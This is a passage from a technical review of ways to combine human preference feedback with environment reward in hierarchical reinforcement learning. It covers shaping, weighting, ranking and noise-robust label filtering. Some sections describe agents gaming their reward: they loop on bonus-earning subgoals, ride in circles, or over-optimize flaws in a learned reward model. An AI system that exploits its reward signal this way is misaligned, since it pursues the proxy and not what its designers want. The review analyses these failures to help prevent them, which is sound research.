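The condition above compares single choices, but the controller collects a bonus every time it chooses. Suppose β is 0.7 and the reward model gives a bonus of 0.9 to each of the three choices that lead to the goal, and the same bonus to a subgoal that people like but that doesn't lead to the goal. Each choice then adds 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to the controller's reward. A controller that reaches the goal in three choices receives 0.81 in bonuses and 0.70 for the goal, a total of 1.51, and the episode ends. A controller that picks the liked subgoal ten times without reaching the goal receives 2.70.

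Without discounting, β would have to exceed 0.86 to make finishing the better option. If the episode allowed 20 choices, β would have to exceed 0.94. A weight high enough to correct one bad comparison can therefore be too low to make the agent finish the task.

The reward model has no natural zero, which makes the problem worse. Subtracting 0.9 from every score does not change any Bradley–Terry prediction, but the ten repeated choices now earn 0 and finishing earns 0.70. Two reward models that fit the labels equally well can therefore lead to opposite behaviour when episodes differ in length.

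Agents do fall into such loops. In a classic case, a simulated cyclist that earned reward for progress towards its goal learned to ride in circles. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) add human feedback to the score in Atari games, and they warn that the agent may start cycling early in training, when feedback is scarce. To counter this, they add a penalty that offsets the bonus whenever the screen barely changes between steps. The penalty discourages standing still, but it would not apply to an agent that walks around a larger loop.

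### Paying for progress

Ng and colleagues found a general way to prevent these loops, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which is a number for how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the environment reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains extra reward when the potential rises and loses it when the potential falls. The table shows this for the key-and-door task, using invented potentials and, for simplicity, γ = 1. The goal's potential is 0 because the episode ends there.

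| Move | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward | Extra plus environment reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to key | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Key to door | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Door to goal | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 0 | 1 |

The total is still 1, but the agent now gets half of it for reaching the key. Srivastava and Jerath likewise describe the effect as spreading a sparse reward over intermediate steps. An agent that walks from the key back to the start loses the 0.5 it gained, so going in circles earns nothing.

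The terms also cancel when γ is below 1. Over T moves, the discounted extra rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the final potential is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy starts in s₀, so this term changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

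*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on all the states the agent has visited. A potential can therefore rise as the agent reaches each subgoal in a series, even if the current state does not record which ones it has reached.

### What a controller needs for the terms to cancel

A controller's choices last many steps, so the discount has to match their length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the value of a choice that lasts k steps as the reward collected along the way plus γᵏ times the value of the state where it ends. The extra reward must therefore be γᵏΦ(s′) − Φ(s). With k = 10 and γ = 0.99, γᵏ is about 0.904. Using γ instead would make the extra reward too large by about 0.086 × Φ(s′) at every choice, which brings back a small repeated bonus for staying where the potential Φ is high. Srivastava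 and Jerath use γ, but all their choices last c steps, so the terms still cancel as long as the controller discounts once per choice.

The potential at the end of an episode must also be the same for every outcome. Suppose training cuts an episode off after ten choices while the agent is standing at the door. If the door's potential of 0.8 stays in the sum, the agent earns 0.8 for waiting there.

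Preference scores do not fit the formula directly. HhP's reward model scores a subgoal in a given state, while Φ(s) depends on the state alone. A designer could score the state the agent reaches, or define the potential over pairs, as Srivastava and Jerath do:

F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g).

The term left after cancellation is then −Φ(s₀, g₀), which depends on the first subgoal chosen. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that the agent must remove such potentials from its learned values to keep the guarantee. Otherwise a subgoal scored 0.9 loses 0.9 and one scored 0.6 loses 0.6, which biases the controller against the subgoal people preferred.

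The reward model also changes as new labels arrive. The terms still cancel if each potential has the same value in both shaping rewards where it appears, and researchers have proved this for potentials that vary with time. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods and examines when such guarantees hold for methods that use stored experience or rescale rewards. Both cases matter here because MENTOR and PIPER learn from stored experience and HhP rescales its bonus.

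Even a correct potential preserves the best controller only for a given low-level policy. Klissarov and colleagues explain that the standard theory of options, which are actions that last several steps, assumes a fixed set of options that each run until they end. The low-level policy usually changes during training, and the best controller changes with it. Shaping neither worsens nor solves this problem.

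Potential-based shaping suits designers who trust the environment reward. It can speed up learning without changing what the agent ends up learning, so bad advice can only slow training. In the vase example, however, people's preference for the longer route would cancel out, and a fully trained agent would still walk through the vase.

### Fading the human signal

A simpler way to make the environment reward prevail eventually is to shrink the human signal over time. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) compared eight ways of combining the two signals. They built on TAMER, in which a trainer watches the agent and presses buttons to approve or disapprove, and a model learns to predict this feedback for each action. Their agents had no hierarchy. The task was Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth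 between two hills to climb one. The agent loses 1 point per step until the car succeeds.

Knox and Stone call environment reward "flawless by definition" and human feedback rich but flawed, so they wanted the human influence to fade over time. In their most direct method, the agent learns from the environment reward plus a weight times the predicted feedback, and the weight falls by 2% after each episode. It halves in 34 episodes and reaches 13% of its starting value after 100. In the example with subgoals A and B, a β of 0.6, or a λ of 0.67, leads the controller to follow the bad advice. Under this schedule, λ would drop below the critical value of 0.5 after 15 episodes, and the controller's rewards would favor A from then on.

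However, the schedule keeps reducing the weight on the advice whether or not the agent has learned anything. If random movement needs a thousand episodes to produce the first +1, as in the key-and-door example, the advice will have almost no weight long before the environment reward can guide the agent. Mountain Car does not test this because its agent receives reward from the first step.

Three of the four methods that beat plain reinforcement learning on both total and final reward used a fading weight, and none of the worst four did. This supports fading, but the methods also differed in other ways. The method that turned human feedback into a potential had the least effect. Knox and Stone suggest that their trainers' feedback showed which action was better in a given state but gave little information about which states were better. Labels that compare how good it is to be in each subgoal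 state might suit a potential better.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) then tested the four most successful methods on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The table compares each method's performance with that of plain reinforcement learning and of following the human model alone.

| Method | Where the predicted feedback enters | Mountain Car | Pole balancing |
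|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward the agent learns from | Better than plain learning | No significant effect |
| Q augmentation | The agent's value estimates, during both learning and action choice | Better than plain learning | Better than both, but behind the next two |
| Action biasing | The value estimates, during action choice only | Better than both | Better than both |
| Control sharing | The human model picks some of the actions | Better than both | Better than both |

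Adding feedback to the reward, as HhP does, was the weakest of the four methods. Knox and Stone argue that a bonus guides exploration only indirectly, by altering the reward, while action biasing guides exploration directly and lets the agent learn accurate values from its experience.

A controller could use action biasing too. It would learn the environment return of each subgoal and add the preference score only when choosing, so bonuses would never accumulate in its value estimates. In the earlier example, the liked subgoal and the useful ones all have a score of 0.9, so the scores would not affect the choice and the controller would head for the goal. Knox and Stone did not test this idea on hierarchical agents, and a large enough score could still make the controller repeat a useless choice until the weight faded.

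Their 2012 paper also replaces the fixed schedule with one that responds to the trainer. The weight rises in situations similar to those that recently received feedback and decays when the trainer stops, so a trainer can step in at any time to correct one part of the behaviour. The maximum weights for action biasing were 100 on Mountain Car and 200 on pole balancing. For comparison, the value estimates on Mountain Car started at about −120 in the earlier study, so a weight of 1 would hardly have changed any choices. Agents did better with this method than with plain reinforcement learning in every condition, although each condition had only three runs and one of the researchers did all the training.

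Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that one method is best everywhere. They suspect that steering actions directly works best only when the trainer makes few mistakes and has enough influence. Their agent chooses one of the same four methods for each episode and gradually favors those that earn the most environment return. They report that this worked in a small version of *Pac-Man* and in pole balancing, with both simulated and real trainers. The human weight also falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 30,000 episodes of *Pac-Man*.

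All these schedules assume that the environment reward is right. Hussonnois and colleagues treat human feedback as the better guide to what people want, so they raise its weight during training instead.

### Paying only when the reward model is confident

A designer can also keep the weight fixed and withhold the bonus when the reward model's predictions are uncertain. In FRESH, a person looks through recorded play and marks actions and states as good or bad. A network with ten output branches learns from these marks. Each branch trains on a different random sample of them, so the branches' predictions tend to differ in unfamiliar situations. The agent gets an extra reward of 0.2 for taking the action the network rates best and 0.1 for reaching a state it rates as good, but only if the branches' predictions are similar enough.

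Xiao and colleagues tested FRESH on two Atari games that standard methods play badly because the score arrives late. On *Bowling* it averaged 187 points, about 21% more than a human expert and far above the 70.5 of the best standard method they list. On *Skiing* it matched the expert. They found that keeping the two weights constant worked well, although they could have let them decrease over time.

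The *Bowling* score is weak evidence for the value of combining the signals, because Deep TAMER, which learns from human feedback alone, scored about 180. *Skiing* is stronger evidence, because in that game FRESH outperformed an agent that only followed the feedback network.

The best setting of the confidence test kept about 97% of the network's judgements of actions and 85% of its judgements of states. Scores fell when Xiao and colleagues rejected many more judgements or accepted nearly all of them. For actions, the published formula takes the standard deviation of the action numbers chosen by the network's branches, so a split between actions 1 and 4 counts as more uncertain than a split between 1 and 2, even though the numbering is arbitrary.

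High confidence also doesn't mean the feedback is correct. Xiao and colleagues assume that the environment reward defines the goal accurately and that people sometimes err, but their filter only removes guesses about unfamiliar situations and never compares the feedback with the environment reward. If a person consistently marks "go to the goal" as good while the door is locked, all ten branches will learn this and the agent will receive the full bonus.

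### Learning a weight for each situation

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, do check advice against the environment reward. Their agent learns from

environment reward + z(s, a) × bonus(s, a),

where z is a weight that can differ for every state and action. They set this up as a bilevel problem, like the one in DIPPER. The inner problem is to find the policy that earns the most combined reward for given weights. The outer problem is to find the weights whose resulting policy earns the most environment reward. In practice, the system updates the policy a little, estimates how a change in each weight would have altered that update, and moves the weights in the direction that raises environment return. MENTOR also adjusts a weight during training, but its α only keeps subgoals within reach.

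A learned weight can become negative, which turns consistently bad advice into good advice. Hu and colleagues tested this on pole balancing with a bonus that penalized the agent for righting the pole. In the version with continuous actions, two of their three algorithms reached about 180 of a possible 200 steps, close to the score with no bonus, and the third reached 130. Simply adding the bonus kept the score low throughout. So did a method that converts any bonus into potentials, even though such methods are meant to preserve the best policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* cites later work showing that this conversion can change the best policy, and that fading the bonus to zero by the end of training restores the guarantee.

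In these tests the bonus was either all good or all bad, so one learned weight for the whole task was enough. It did better than the separate weights, presumably because there was much less to learn. Hu and colleagues therefore ran another test with a bonus that was half helpful and half harmful. The agent earned 0.1 for righting the pole when it leaned right and lost 0.1 for righting it when it leaned left. No single weight can fix this, because a positive weight rewards the wrong action when the pole leans left and a negative weight does so when it leans right. The separate weights performed best in this test, and their learned values varied with the position of the cart and the angle of the pole.

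A controller that gets good advice about keys and bad advice about doors would need the same flexibility. But in pole balancing, the environment gives a reward of −1 whenever the pole falls, so the agent can learn something about the advice from every failure. Before the first success in the key-and-door task, changing the weights doesn't change the return, so they would stay at their starting values when bad advice does the most harm. These tests also used scripted bonuses and non-hierarchical agents.

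Of the methods compared here, this one relies most on the environment reward being right. Hu and colleagues also trained simulated walking robots with a bonus for using little force, which earlier researchers had used as a safety constraint. On two of the five robots, the learned weights led the agent to use more force than agents trained with the other methods, because that earned more environment reward. This was the result Hu and colleagues wanted. If the bonus had stood for something people cared about, such as not breaking a vase, the agent would have learned to ignore it or even to do the opposite.

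Changing the weights during training adds to the non-stationarity that a hierarchical agent faces. How the speed of these changes relates to the stability of learning is unresolved, according to Bahrpeyma's survey.

### Ranking the signals

Designers can avoid weights by ranking the signals in order of importance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of this called HERON. "Hierarchical" in the title refers to the ranking, and the agents do not choose subgoals.

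HERON first compares two attempts on the most important signal. If they differ by more than a margin, normally one standard deviation of that signal, the better attempt wins. Otherwise HERON moves on to the next signal, and it discards the pair if no signal separates them. A reward model then learns from the results through the Bradley–Terry formula. A sparse environment reward always comes first in the order. A reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, so a success always beats a failure and the other signals only break ties. PIPER's very small α has much the same effect.

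The size of a signal matters much less in such a comparison than in a weighted sum. Doubling a signal's values doubles its influence on a weighted sum, but in the comparison its margin doubles too. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with simulated traffic lights by changing the speed of the cars halfway through training. HERON still reached a high reward, while the weighted sum did so only with a much lower learning rate, which slowed learning and led to a worse final result.

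Without the change of speed, HERON also beat the best weighted sum found, and even an agent trained directly on the reward used for scoring. Its lead was much smaller on a set of programming problems, where it solved 10.2% with 50 tries each, compared with 9.8% for the best hand-designed reward. On a simulated running robot, whose signals have no clear order of importance, it scored 0.62, about the same as a weighted sum and well below the 0.94 of an agent trained on the true reward.

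Ranking the environment reward first does not guarantee that it wins. In the earlier example, subgoal A succeeds 60% of the time and subgoal B succeeds 20% of the time. If HERON compares one attempt at each, A succeeds and B fails in 48% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 8%. The other 44% are ties, which HERON awards to B because people prefer it. B therefore wins 52% of the comparisons, and it gets the higher score if the reward model's only input is the controller's choice of subgoal. Comparing success rates over many attempts would avoid this.

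A ranking also forces the designer to decide which signal is right, and it allows no trade-off between them beyond the margins. If the environment reward ranks first, an agent that breaks the vase and gets the key beats one that keeps the vase intact but doesn't get the key. If the preference for an intact vase ranks first, an agent that never leaves its starting square beats one that reaches the goal but breaks the vase.

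## What happens when the human feedback is wrong

Weights and rankings determine whether environment reward can override a wrong preference. The harm the preference does before that depends on the kind of error that caused it, and a defence against one kind may not work against another.

### Four kinds of error

Random slips are the simplest kind of feedback error. An annotator with five seconds to answer might mean to choose "get the key" but press the button for "walk to the far wall". If asked again a minute later, the same person would probably answer correctly.

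Other errors come from a lack of knowledge. An annotator who doesn't know that the door is locked sees no use for the key and chooses "open the door". Other annotators who don't know this will tend to make the same mistake, however carefully they answer.

People can give systematically biased feedback even when they know the facts. Someone who knows about the lock may still favor whichever subgoal looks closer to the goal, as Zhou and colleagues expect people to do.

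The reward model can also be wrong even when every label is right. For example, if nobody has compared "stand in the corner behind the door" with anything, the network might happen to give it a score of 0.95. The controller optimizes for high scores, so it may find this one and keep choosing that corner.

More labels help with random errors. If annotators independently get 20% of comparisons wrong, the majority of five labels for the same pair is wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of 15 about 0.4% of the time. Training with the Bradley–Terry formula averages out random errors in a similar way, so the key still scores higher than the wall. But if all 15 annotators wrongly think the door is unlocked, the extra labels only reinforce that mistake in the reward model.

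### Random errors in HhP

Bougie and Ichise tested HhP by replacing the annotator's answer with a worse one in 5%, 10% or 20% of comparisons. The table gives average scores for the Atari games and success rates for the other two tasks, over ten training runs. KeyCorridor is a Minigrid task with several rooms and a locked door.

| Task | No added errors | 5% | 10% | 20% | Loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
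| Montezuma's Revenge | 19,914 | 18,657 | 16,569 | 15,028 | 25% |
| Private Eye | 68,874 | 66,145 | 63,693 | 58,304 | 15% |
| Gravitar | 3,100 | 2,941 | 2,836 | 2,564 | 17% |
| Pitfall | 1,288 | 992 | 759 | 704 | 45% |
| KeyCorridor | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 15% |
| Pick and Place | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 22% |

Bougie and Ichise conclude that HhP is "reasonably robust" to such errors. That seems fair for *Private Eye*, *Gravitar* and KeyCorridor, where the agent lost about a sixth of its performance when one label in five was wrong. But the description is too generous for *Pitfall*, where the score fell by 23% at the lowest error rate and by almost half at the highest. On Pick and Place, the agent coped well with 5% errors but lost 15 percentage points when the rate rose to 10%.

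Human labels remained useful even with these errors. HhP scored higher with human labels, 20% of which were wrong, than with synthetic labels on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Private Eye* and *Pitfall*. On *Gravitar*, it scored higher with synthetic labels (2,947 against 2,564).

Bougie and Ichise give two reasons for HhP's resilience: the reward model can learn from correct labels on similar subgoals, and the controller can learn from its own experience. A third reason may be that HhP's scores lie between 0 and 1, which limits the reward model's confidence to 73%. With enough labels for a pair, the model would reach that limit whether people were right 80% of the time or always. However, HhP collects few labels, so a pair's only label may be wrong.

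### Errors that people make themselves

Bougie and Ichise also trained HhP with labels from a non-expert, who knew the game's controls but not how the game worked. The annotators they call experts had tried each task for an hour. After training, the non-expert judged 500 randomly chosen comparisons for each game. The last column shows how often the non-expert disagreed with the expert, excluding comparisons the non-expert could not judge.

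| Game | Expert labels | Non-expert labels | Loss | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 19,914 | 16,125 | 19% | 5% |
| Private Eye | 68,874 | 57,090 | 17% | 7% |
| Gravitar | 3,100 | 3,081 | 1% | 4% |
| Pitfall | 1,288 | 1,022 | 21% | 8% |
| Seaquest | 17,143 | 16,062 | 6% | 11% |
| Solaris | 3,996 | 3,747 | 6% | 3% |

How often the non-expert disagreed with the expert was a poor predictor of how much the agent's score fell. Disagreement was highest on *Seaquest*, where the score fell by only 6%. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, they disagreed 5% of the time and the score fell by 19%, whereas random errors at the same rate lowered it by only 6%. People who don't know the game may make mistakes about the subgoals that matter most, such as what a key is for. But *Gravitar* shows no such effect, and disagreement was measured on a random sample of 500 comparisons, while HhP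 queries people about cases where its reward model is uncertain. The non-expert may have made more mistakes on those.

Zhou and colleagues compared human labels with those from their script on FetchPush and Four Rooms, and found that they differed in 10% to 20% of cases. Some of these differences may not be human errors, because the FetchPush script considers only straight-line distance. The reward model matched about 80% of its training labels on FetchPush and 75% on Four Rooms.

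They conclude that MENTOR can handle these inaccuracies, since agents learned about as fast from human labels as from scripted ones. But they trained only one agent per task on human labels, compared with five on scripted labels. MENTOR's training time can vary by hundreds of episodes between runs with the same settings, so a comparison based on one run could miss a substantial difference.

These tests provide little evidence about mistakes that many annotators share. The errors added in HhP were independent of each other, and its non-expert labels came from one person. MENTOR's scripted labels are consistently biased towards subgoals near the target, but its distance limit is designed to counter that bias. Neither paper tests what happens when labels consistently favor a subgoal that is easy to reach but useless.

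### Filtering out suspect labels

The most direct defence is to find the wrong labels and remove them. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this for agents that learn from comparisons of short clips, without a hierarchy or environment reward. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions, so a label that strongly contradicts a partly trained reward model is more likely to be a mistake.

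RIME measures the contradiction as −ln p, where p is the model's predicted chance of the choice the person made. This is 0.69 when p is 50%, 2.3 when p is 10% and 6.9 when p is 0.1%. RIME keeps labels below a lower threshold, reverses those above 6.9 and discards the rest. The lower threshold is

−ln ρ + ρ/2 + m · s.

Here ρ (rho) is the largest training loss among the labels RIME trusted at its last update, s is the standard deviation of the contradiction scores, and m falls from 3 to 1 during training. The filter is therefore lenient at first, when the model is still unreliable. If ρ is 0.3, s is 0.2 and m is 1, the threshold is about 1.55, and RIME stops trusting any label to which the model assigned a probability below 21%.

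The filter depends on having a reasonable reward model from the start, so before any labels arrive, RIME trains the model to predict a reward for visiting new states. With 30% of labels wrong, a simulated two-legged walker earned a return of 741 with the full method, 457 without this pretraining, and 431 with PEBBLE, the method RIME builds on. On a task where a robot arm presses a button, RIME succeeded 80% of the time and PEBBLE 22%.

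RIME needs many labels to learn well from feedback that is partly wrong. On the button task, with 30% of the labels wrong, reducing the number of labels from 20,000 to 10,000 lowered its success rate from 80% to 39%. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this need for labels, as well as the extra settings a designer has to tune.

In another test of RIME, five students who knew nothing about robotics gave 100 labels to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Almost 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts, but RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. This is impressive for so few labels, though it is a single task, and some of the disagreement may reflect different ideas of a good backflip.

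RIME's filter would need changes before it could work on the subgoal scores in HhP or MENTOR. The range of these scores is so limited that even the worse option has at least a 27% predicted chance of being preferred, so the contradiction between a label and the prediction never exceeds about 1.3. RIME's threshold for reversing a label is 6.9, so no label would be reversed.

### Errors that follow a pattern

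Random reversals are the easiest errors for such a filter to find. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME on errors that depend on what the clips show. They made a wrong label more likely when the clips looked alike, when the clips differed in how hard the robot used its joints, or when the reward model was uncertain about the comparison. They tested these patterns separately and in combination.

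Li and colleagues used a script to supply the labels and made 10% to 40% of them wrong. They tested three simulated walking or running robots and three robot-arm tasks, with five training runs for each setting. The table shows the final returns for one of the robots, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah.

| Method and type of error | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
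| RIME, random errors | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| RIME, errors where the model is uncertain | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| PEBBLE, random errors | 635 | 584 | 466 | 234 |
| PEBBLE, errors where the model is uncertain | 673 | 488 | 322 | 188 |

RIME's formula may explain why it did so badly in the second row. When the reward model is uncertain, it gives each option a chance of about 50%, so a wrong label has a contradiction score of only about 0.69 and can easily pass the filter. The model then learns from the wrong label, and the filter may start rejecting correct labels that contradict what the model has learned.

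Whether patterned errors did more harm than random ones depended on the error rate and the robot. On the three walking and running robots, patterned errors lowered RIME's return more than random errors did in 20 of 24 comparisons at a 10% error rate, but in only 11 of 24 at 20%. On the two-legged walker, at error rates of 10% to 30%, RIME did slightly better with errors in uncertain cases than with random errors.

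Li and colleagues then compared RIME with three methods that have no filter, PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE. They report that RIME was not consistently the best in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on the walker and 56% on a four-legged robot, but they don't explain how they counted. Their lists of final returns, which cover seven patterns of error at four error rates, support a weaker claim. An unfiltered method beat RIME in 24 of these 28 cases on HalfCheetah, 13 on the walker and 8 on the four-legged robot. A filter designed for random errors can therefore do worse than no filter, though not always.

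Some patterned errors are less harmful than random ones. With 40% of labels wrong, RIME's walker earned 360 when the errors were concentrated on similar clips and 120 when they were random. Confusing two nearly equal options does little harm. In the key-and-door task, it hardly matters if a person prefers the square to the left of the key over the square to the right, but preferring the locked door matters a lot.

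Li and colleagues used image-reading language models to judge which of two images showed a pole standing more upright on a cart. The smallest model was wrong 46% of the time, little better than guessing, but most of its errors were on images that looked alike. An agent trained on its labels finished with a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained on labels with the same share of random errors. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which comparisons people get wrong.

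People do make more mistakes on close comparisons. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues asked people to compare clips of simulated robots, and the answers matched the true ranking less often as the difference in return shrank. They also show mathematically that a common way of choosing questions, asking about pairs on which several reward models disagree, tends to select pairs with similar returns. HhP carries a similar risk because it asks about uncertain subgoals and compares each with the controller's second most likely choice. Many of its questions may therefore be hard for people too, although mistakes between options of nearly equal value would do little damage.

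### Ruling out reward functions cautiously

Another defence keeps the wrong labels but limits their effect. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a large set of possible reward functions and uses labels to eliminate those that don't fit. Without protection, one wrong label could permanently eliminate the true reward function.

Their method therefore collects labels in batches of ten and counts how many each reward function agrees with. The designer sets a ceiling on the share of labels that could be wrong. If the ceiling is 20%, a reward function stays in the set if it agrees with at least eight of the ten labels. The true reward function agrees with every correct label, so it stays in the set after any batch with at most two wrong labels, and the method does not have to identify which ones are wrong.

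With 30% of labels reversed, a simulated walker scored 417 with this method and 277 with PEBBLE's reward learning. With all labels correct, the scores were close, at 459 and 444. When 20% of labels were wrong, setting the ceiling too high, at 30%, made little difference, but setting it at zero lowered performance sharply. Xie and colleagues expect a higher ceiling to require more labels, because each batch rules out less.

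The guarantee is more fragile than these results suggest, because the ceiling applies to every batch, not to the average. If each label independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, about 32% of batches will contain more than two mistakes. Any such batch eliminates the true reward function, and the chance of getting at least one among ten batches is about 98%. The tests seem to have avoided this by reversing a fixed share of the labels in each batch. A real designer would have to set the ceiling well above the average error rate.

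Mistakes that annotators share are also a problem for this method. Suppose the annotators wrongly think the door is unlocked, and four of the ten comparisons in a batch depend on that. The true reward function gets six votes and is eliminated, while a reward function that contains the same mistake gets all ten. The votes can't reveal the mistake because they measure agreement with the annotators.

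### Using human feedback only to explore

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) describes Human-Guided Exploration (HuGE), a method that keeps human preferences out of the agent's reward. People's comparisons instead train a goal selector, which picks the most promising of the places the agent has visited. The agent goes there using its current policy and then moves at random for a fixed number of steps. Training treats the places it reached as if they had been its goals, so the policy learns to reach them.

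In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, the selector's preferences affect where the agent gathers experience, but they are never used as a reward to train the policy. If a person wrongly prefers the far wall to the key, the agent goes to the wall, explores around it and learns how to reach it. That wastes time, but the policy does not learn to value reaching the wall. When the agent later has to reach the final goal, it pursues it directly.

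This protects well against random slips, because a correct label can send the next trip somewhere useful. It protects less well against a mistake that the labelers share. If the labels always favor the wall, the agent may never pick up the key, and without that experience it cannot learn to open the door. Like MENTOR, the method also needs a goal that the designer can specify as a state. It cannot respect a preference for leaving the vase intact, because people's judgements don't affect what counts as success.

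### When the agent exploits the reward model

None of these defences deals fully with a reward model that is wrong about things nobody has labelled. Picking the subgoal with the highest score favours subgoals the model overestimates, and the effect grows with the number of subgoals. Suppose every subgoal deserves a score of 0.5, but the reward model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest score will be about 0.62 with five subgoals and about 0.75 with 100.

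A controller with a short list of subgoals, as in HhP, therefore has fewer errors to exploit than one that can choose any state, as in MENTOR. MENTOR's distance limit rules out some of those states, but the controller can still choose an overrated subgoal close to the agent.

Researchers call this problem over-optimization, and much of the evidence for it comes from language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that researchers measure it by comparing the score from the reward model used in training with the score from a separate model that the agent has not trained against. The larger the gap, the more the agent is exploiting quirks of the training reward model instead of doing what people wanted.

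*CriticHack* (2026) finds the same problem in robotics, with reward models that judge a robot's behaviour from images. It shows that a model can be accurate on a fixed set of examples and still fail on the behaviours that training makes more common. It also cites a case in which a reward model gave credit to robots that had handled the wrong object. This is a reason for caution about MENTOR's figures of 75% and 80%, which measure the reward model's accuracy on its training labels, not on the subgoals a trained controller would seek out.

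Exploitation does not require long training either. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports it in sampling-based control, where a planner generates many possible action sequences and favors those with the best predicted scores. Xie and colleagues use this type of planner in their tests.

New labels can correct an overrated subgoal if people get to see it. MENTOR collects labels on the controller's recent choices, so people are likely to see a subgoal that the controller has started to exploit. HhP collects labels only where scores are uncertain, so it may never collect one for a subgoal that the model confidently overrates. A bonus that depends on the model's confidence may miss such a subgoal too. HhP's other protection is the environment return.

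### Whether hierarchy protects the agent

Zhou and colleagues argue that hierarchy itself makes noisy preferences less harmful, because in their design the reward model's mistakes never enter the low-level policy's reward. They say such feedback would be unsuitable for the lower level, where noise could prevent the agent from completing its task.

The argument is sound for the agent's movement skills. Suppose people wrongly prefer that the agent go to the far wall instead of the key. The low-level policy still gets rewarded for reaching its subgoal, so it learns to walk properly, and what it learns on the way to the wall may help it reach the key later. In a single-level agent, the faulty reward model would score the movements directly, so correcting the model could mean relearning many of them. A hierarchical agent might only need to change one high-level decision.

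Each subgoal the high-level controller chooses determines many actions. A single wrong action wastes a step or two, while a wrong subgoal in a system like HIRO uses up ten. If each subgoal independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, 86% of episodes with three decisions contain no wrong subgoal, but only 36% of episodes with 20 decisions do. A consistent mistake is worse, because the controller repeats it in every episode, and improving the low-level policy only makes the agent reach the wrong place more reliably.

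Wrong subgoals also affect what the low level practises, especially in HhP, which trains a separate policy for each subgoal. If the controller has always preferred the wall, the policy for fetching the key has had little training. Even after people correct their labels, the first attempts at the key may fail, and those failures count against the right choice in the controller's training.

The published results do not show that hierarchical agents tolerate errors better overall than single-level agents. The studies of RIME, patterned errors and hypothesis cutting all used single-level agents, and neither HhP nor MENTOR was compared with a single-level version trained on the same wrong labels. As a rough comparison, Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which single-level PEBBLE lost about 20% of its performance at a 10% error rate. At the same rate, HhP lost between 8% and 41%, depending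 on the task, even though its controller could also learn from environment reward.

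## What people should be asked to judge

People's error rates also depend on what they are asked. A designer can ask them to name the right action, choose between two subgoals, compare the results of two attempts, or do some combination of these.

### Subgoals or actions

Bougie and Ichise asked HhP's non-expert two of these questions in each of 500 situations per game: which of two subgoals was better, and which action was best. The non-expert could decline either question. The table shows how often the non-expert declined and how often the remaining answers differed from an expert's.

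| Game | Declined to name an action | Declined to compare subgoals | Disagreed on actions | Disagreed on subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 118 | 29 | 12% | 5% |
| Private Eye | 132 | 45 | 21% | 7% |
| Gravitar | 87 | 12 | 13% | 4% |
| Pitfall | 147 | 21 | 15% | 8% |
| Seaquest | 61 | 32 | 19% | 11% |
| Solaris | 85 | 30 | 9% | 3% |

Across all six games, the non-expert declined to answer 21% of the questions about actions and 6% of those about subgoals. Bougie and Ichise conclude that judging outcomes is more intuitive than controlling the agent. The pattern holds in every game, but it comes from one person, and someone else might find the controls easier.

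The two questions also differ in how many options they offer. These games have 18 possible actions, so a person guessing at random would disagree with the expert about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for a choice between two subgoals. Relative to guessing, the gap between the non-expert's disagreement rates is much smaller, and on *Pitfall* it disappears, because the non-expert disagreed about 16% as often as a guesser would on both questions. Several actions can also be equally good, so disagreeing with the expert isn't necessarily a mistake. A fairer test would have people choose between two actions as well as between two subgoals.

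Subgoals have a clearer advantage in time. Each comparison takes 1.6 seconds in HhP, while Bougie and Ichise cite 3 to 5 seconds for comparisons of short clips in earlier work. One subgoal also covers many actions. *DRACULA* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI research assistants, with 8,310 pieces of feedback on which actions users want a system to take. Users judge each action before the system carries it out, so they don't have to review every step of the work.

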